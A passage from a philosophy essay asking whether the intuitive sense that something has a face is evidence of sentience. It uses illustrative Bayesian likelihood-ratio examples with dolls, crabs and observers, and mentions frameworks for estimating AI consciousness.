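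Nussbaum's dilemma also applies to the sense that something has a face. A person who always trusts this feeling must accept that dolls and cardboard triangles have moral status, while someone who trusts it only sometimes needs a way to tell when to trust it. The obvious way is to find out what the thing can feel or do.

But it would be unfair to distrust the sense of a face as much as disgust. Nussbaum distrusts disgust in particular because it is about contamination, and because people who are uncomfortable with having animal bodies project that discomfort onto vulnerable groups. She does not think emotions in general are unreliable. The sense of a face more often leads people to include someone than to exclude them. That makes it kinder, though not necessarily more accurate, as Carlsmith's rescuer shows.

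A more important difference is that we can sometimes check the sense that something has a face. If a nurse feels that a baby is in pain, she can see whether a painkiller changes its behaviour. It's hard to think of a comparable test that would confirm Kass's revulsion at cloning.

McConnell and Kennett also give an example in which feeling does better than reasoning. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, and when he deliberates he finds no reason not to. But his compassion rightly leads him to help Jim, against the mistaken reasoning he learned from a slave-owning society.

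One explanation of such cases is that people take in more than they can use in deliberate thought. Huck has travelled down a river with Jim and knows a good deal about him that he can't turn into an argument. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites Woodward and Allman's defence of emotional reactions as harmless short-cuts to a judgement. McConnell and Kennett are themselves more cautious, and think that feelings should inform our judgements but can't justify them alone.

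### Putting numbers on it

Kahane suggests that if evolution explains only some of our moral beliefs, and we can roughly gauge its influence on each, we should lower our confidence in each in proportion to that influence instead of giving them all up. We can treat the sense that something has a face in the same way. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

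Suppose that, before looking closely at something, a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (her prior probability) that it is sentient. Suppose also that the feeling arises for 90 per cent of sentient things of this kind and 5 per cent of those that are not sentient. Out of 1,000 such things, 100 would be sentient, and 90 of these would produce the feeling. Of the other 900, 45 would also produce it. So 90 of the 135 things that produce the feeling, or about 67 per cent, would be sentient.

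The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the feeling is if the thing is sentient than if it isn't. Here it is 90 divided by 5, or 18. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is again a probability of about 67 per cent.

Now suppose that the things are dolls that a toymaker has built to charm people, and that the feeling arises for 90 per cent of them whether or not they are sentient. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of sentience stays at 10 per cent. That starting point is far too high for a doll, but a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave any starting point unchanged.

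Suppose people get the feeling from 10 per cent of crab-like animals that are sentient and 5 per cent of those that are not. A diner then has a 90 per cent chance of feeling nothing if the crab is sentient and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.95. If he first put the chance that the crab is sentient at 10 per cent, feeling nothing should lower his estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

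| Kind of thing (illustrative figures) | Feeling arises if sentient | Feeling arises if not sentient | Probability of sentience if the feeling comes | Probability of sentience if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things for which the feeling is a good guide | 90% | 5% | About 67% | About 1% |
| Dolls built to charm | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Crab-like animals | 10% | 5% | About 18% | About 9.5% |

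The daughter's feeling therefore counts for more than her father's lack of one. Her feeling should raise the estimate from 10 to about 18 per cent, which doesn't make the crab probably sentient but may affect how someone should treat it. The father's lack of feeling should lower the estimate only to 9.5 per cent. If a 10 per cent chance of agony is a good reason to stun a crab before boiling it, he still has almost as good a reason to do so.

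None of this depends on how strong or vivid the feeling is. The doll's owner may be more affected than the walker who meets the cow, but her feeling is worthless as evidence because of the rates for dolls. The rates can also change. If manufacturers started selling things that raised the 5 per cent in the first row to 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio would drop from 18 to 3, and the same feeling would raise the probability only to 25 per cent.

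The conclusion also depends on the probability someone starts with. A likelihood ratio of 18 would raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to about 95 per cent, but would raise one in a thousand to less than 2 per cent. So two people can agree about how reliable the feeling is and still reasonably disagree about the crab, because they began with different views about crustaceans.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a model for estimating how likely AI systems are to be conscious. The model starts with prior probabilities and revises them with likelihood ratios, separately for each of several "stances", or views of what indicates consciousness. It then averages the results, giving more weight to more plausible stances. On the "person-like" stance, it counts in a system's favour if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. Other stances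 use other evidence, such as a body that the system controls or internal states that represent things as good or bad. How much the feeling should count therefore depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes another framework of this kind, distinguishes how strongly an indicator supports consciousness from its false positive rate, which is how often the indicator appears without the organisation that would be enough for consciousness. When the indicator is the sense of a face, the main problem with dolls is false positives, while the main problem with crabs is that they rarely prompt the feeling at all.

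### When someone already knows the cue

A woman is clearing leaves from a ditch with a garden fork. Something shifts at the edge of the pile, and before she has worked out what it is, she feels that somebody is there and stops. Her feeling is useful evidence because it came from a movement she had barely noticed, nobody arranged the leaves to fool her, and things that move like that in a ditch are usually alive. Then she crouches and finds a hedgehog. The feeling may now be even stronger, but she should no longer use it as evidence, because she can see the animal and knows a fair amount about hedgehogs.

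The same thing can happen before anyone has identified the animal. Suppose a certain movement produces the feeling just as reliably whether or not the thing moving is sentient. Once a person knows that the movement has occurred, the feeling adds no evidence. If the movement has a likelihood ratio of 18, it raises her probability that the thing is sentient from 10 to 67 per cent. If she multiplies the odds by 18 again because she also has the feeling, she will reach 97 per cent by counting one piece of evidence twice.

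It is easy to count the same evidence twice. The daughter might say, "It backed away from the hand, and I could just feel that it was frightened." If she felt this only because the crab backed away, she has given her father one reason, not two.

The feeling still adds evidence if it responds to signs the person hasn't already counted. A farmer may know that a ewe has stopped eating and also sense that she is suffering, perhaps because of how she is standing and holding her ears. His sense is further evidence if it depends partly on her ears and he hasn't already counted them. Huck's compassion may have been like this. The feeling is most informative when it comes more often for sentient things than for non-sentient things of the same kind, when nobody has chosen the cues for their effect on people, and when it sums up signs the person hasn't yet taken into account. Even when an unexpected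 feeling is weak evidence, it can be a good reason to look more closely.

### Ten diners at the tank

Suppose ten diners gather round the tank and all feel that somebody is in there. If each feeling were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, as in the row for crabs, the combined ratio would be 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. The probability would rise from 10 to more than 99 per cent.

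But all ten diners watched the same crab raise its claws. If the claws would have had this effect on almost anyone, then after hearing from one diner we learn hardly anything from the other nine. Treating their reactions as separate evidence would be like Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that a story is true.

Agreement among all humans can have the same weakness. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except when people argue that it must be justified because everybody has it. The explanation undermines that argument, since everybody would have the attitude even if it weren't justified. Singer similarly says that moral ideas shared by all peoples may show only that we have a common evolutionary past. If almost everyone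 feels tenderness when they see large eyes in a round face, that is good evidence about human beings but very little evidence about the moral status of whatever has the face.

Witnesses provide stronger evidence when they respond to different things. One of the diners might have reacted to the claws, while a cook who kept crabs overnight might have noticed an injured one guarding its leg, and a fisherman might have seen crabs avoid a place where something had hurt them. Agreement among even these three would mean much more, because a single misleading cue could not have fooled them all.

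### What a defender of the feeling would dispute

Those who think that we perceive other minds directly will object to using the response to adjust a probability. Nobody, they can say, starts with a 10 per cent chance that a friend is conscious and raises it when he laughs. Wittgenstein's followers could add that we understand what "conscious" means only through dealing with people whose consciousness we don't doubt, so there must be cases that we don't approach by calculation. They are right about friends, but people do doubt whether crabs are conscious, and having doubts of different strengths is already a rough way of assigning probabilities.

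A follower of Huemer would object that the calculation requires us to know how reliable a feeling is before we can trust it. We couldn't meet that requirement for eyesight, they would say, so we should trust the feeling until something counts against it. But the rates can count against it. Once the walker learns that one sort of thing gives him the feeling equally often whether or not anyone is there, he can't go on relying on the feeling for things of that sort.

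The defender has a better case against the claim that the feeling is redundant. Saying that the crab "backed away" from the hand already describes it as a creature with something to avoid, whereas a camera records only that some legs moved. If people can pick out the cue only by first feeling that someone is there, the cue isn't separate evidence that could replace the feeling. This may be common, especially with animals that no one has studied closely. But researchers often find a neutral description eventually, as they did with the grimaces of mice, and then someone who feels nothing for the animal can use the same evidence.

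The rates also average over everybody, and a defender might object that some people perceive more than others. Gaita's nun, for example, was not an average observer of psychiatric patients. The calculation can allow for this by giving each observer different rates. A vet's sense that a dog is in distress might have a likelihood ratio of 18 while a visitor's has a ratio of 2, and we could check this by comparing their impressions with the results of later examinations. We have no such check for crabs, so we can't yet tell how reliable a person is who senses somebody in the tank.

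Finally, a defender would say that the calculation misses what matters most, because it deals only with whether someone can suffer. M could be 100 per cent certain that the Vietnamese mothers were grieving and still hear their grief as shallow. To correct that, she would have to see what their loss meant to them, and she might not be able to do so without feeling something.
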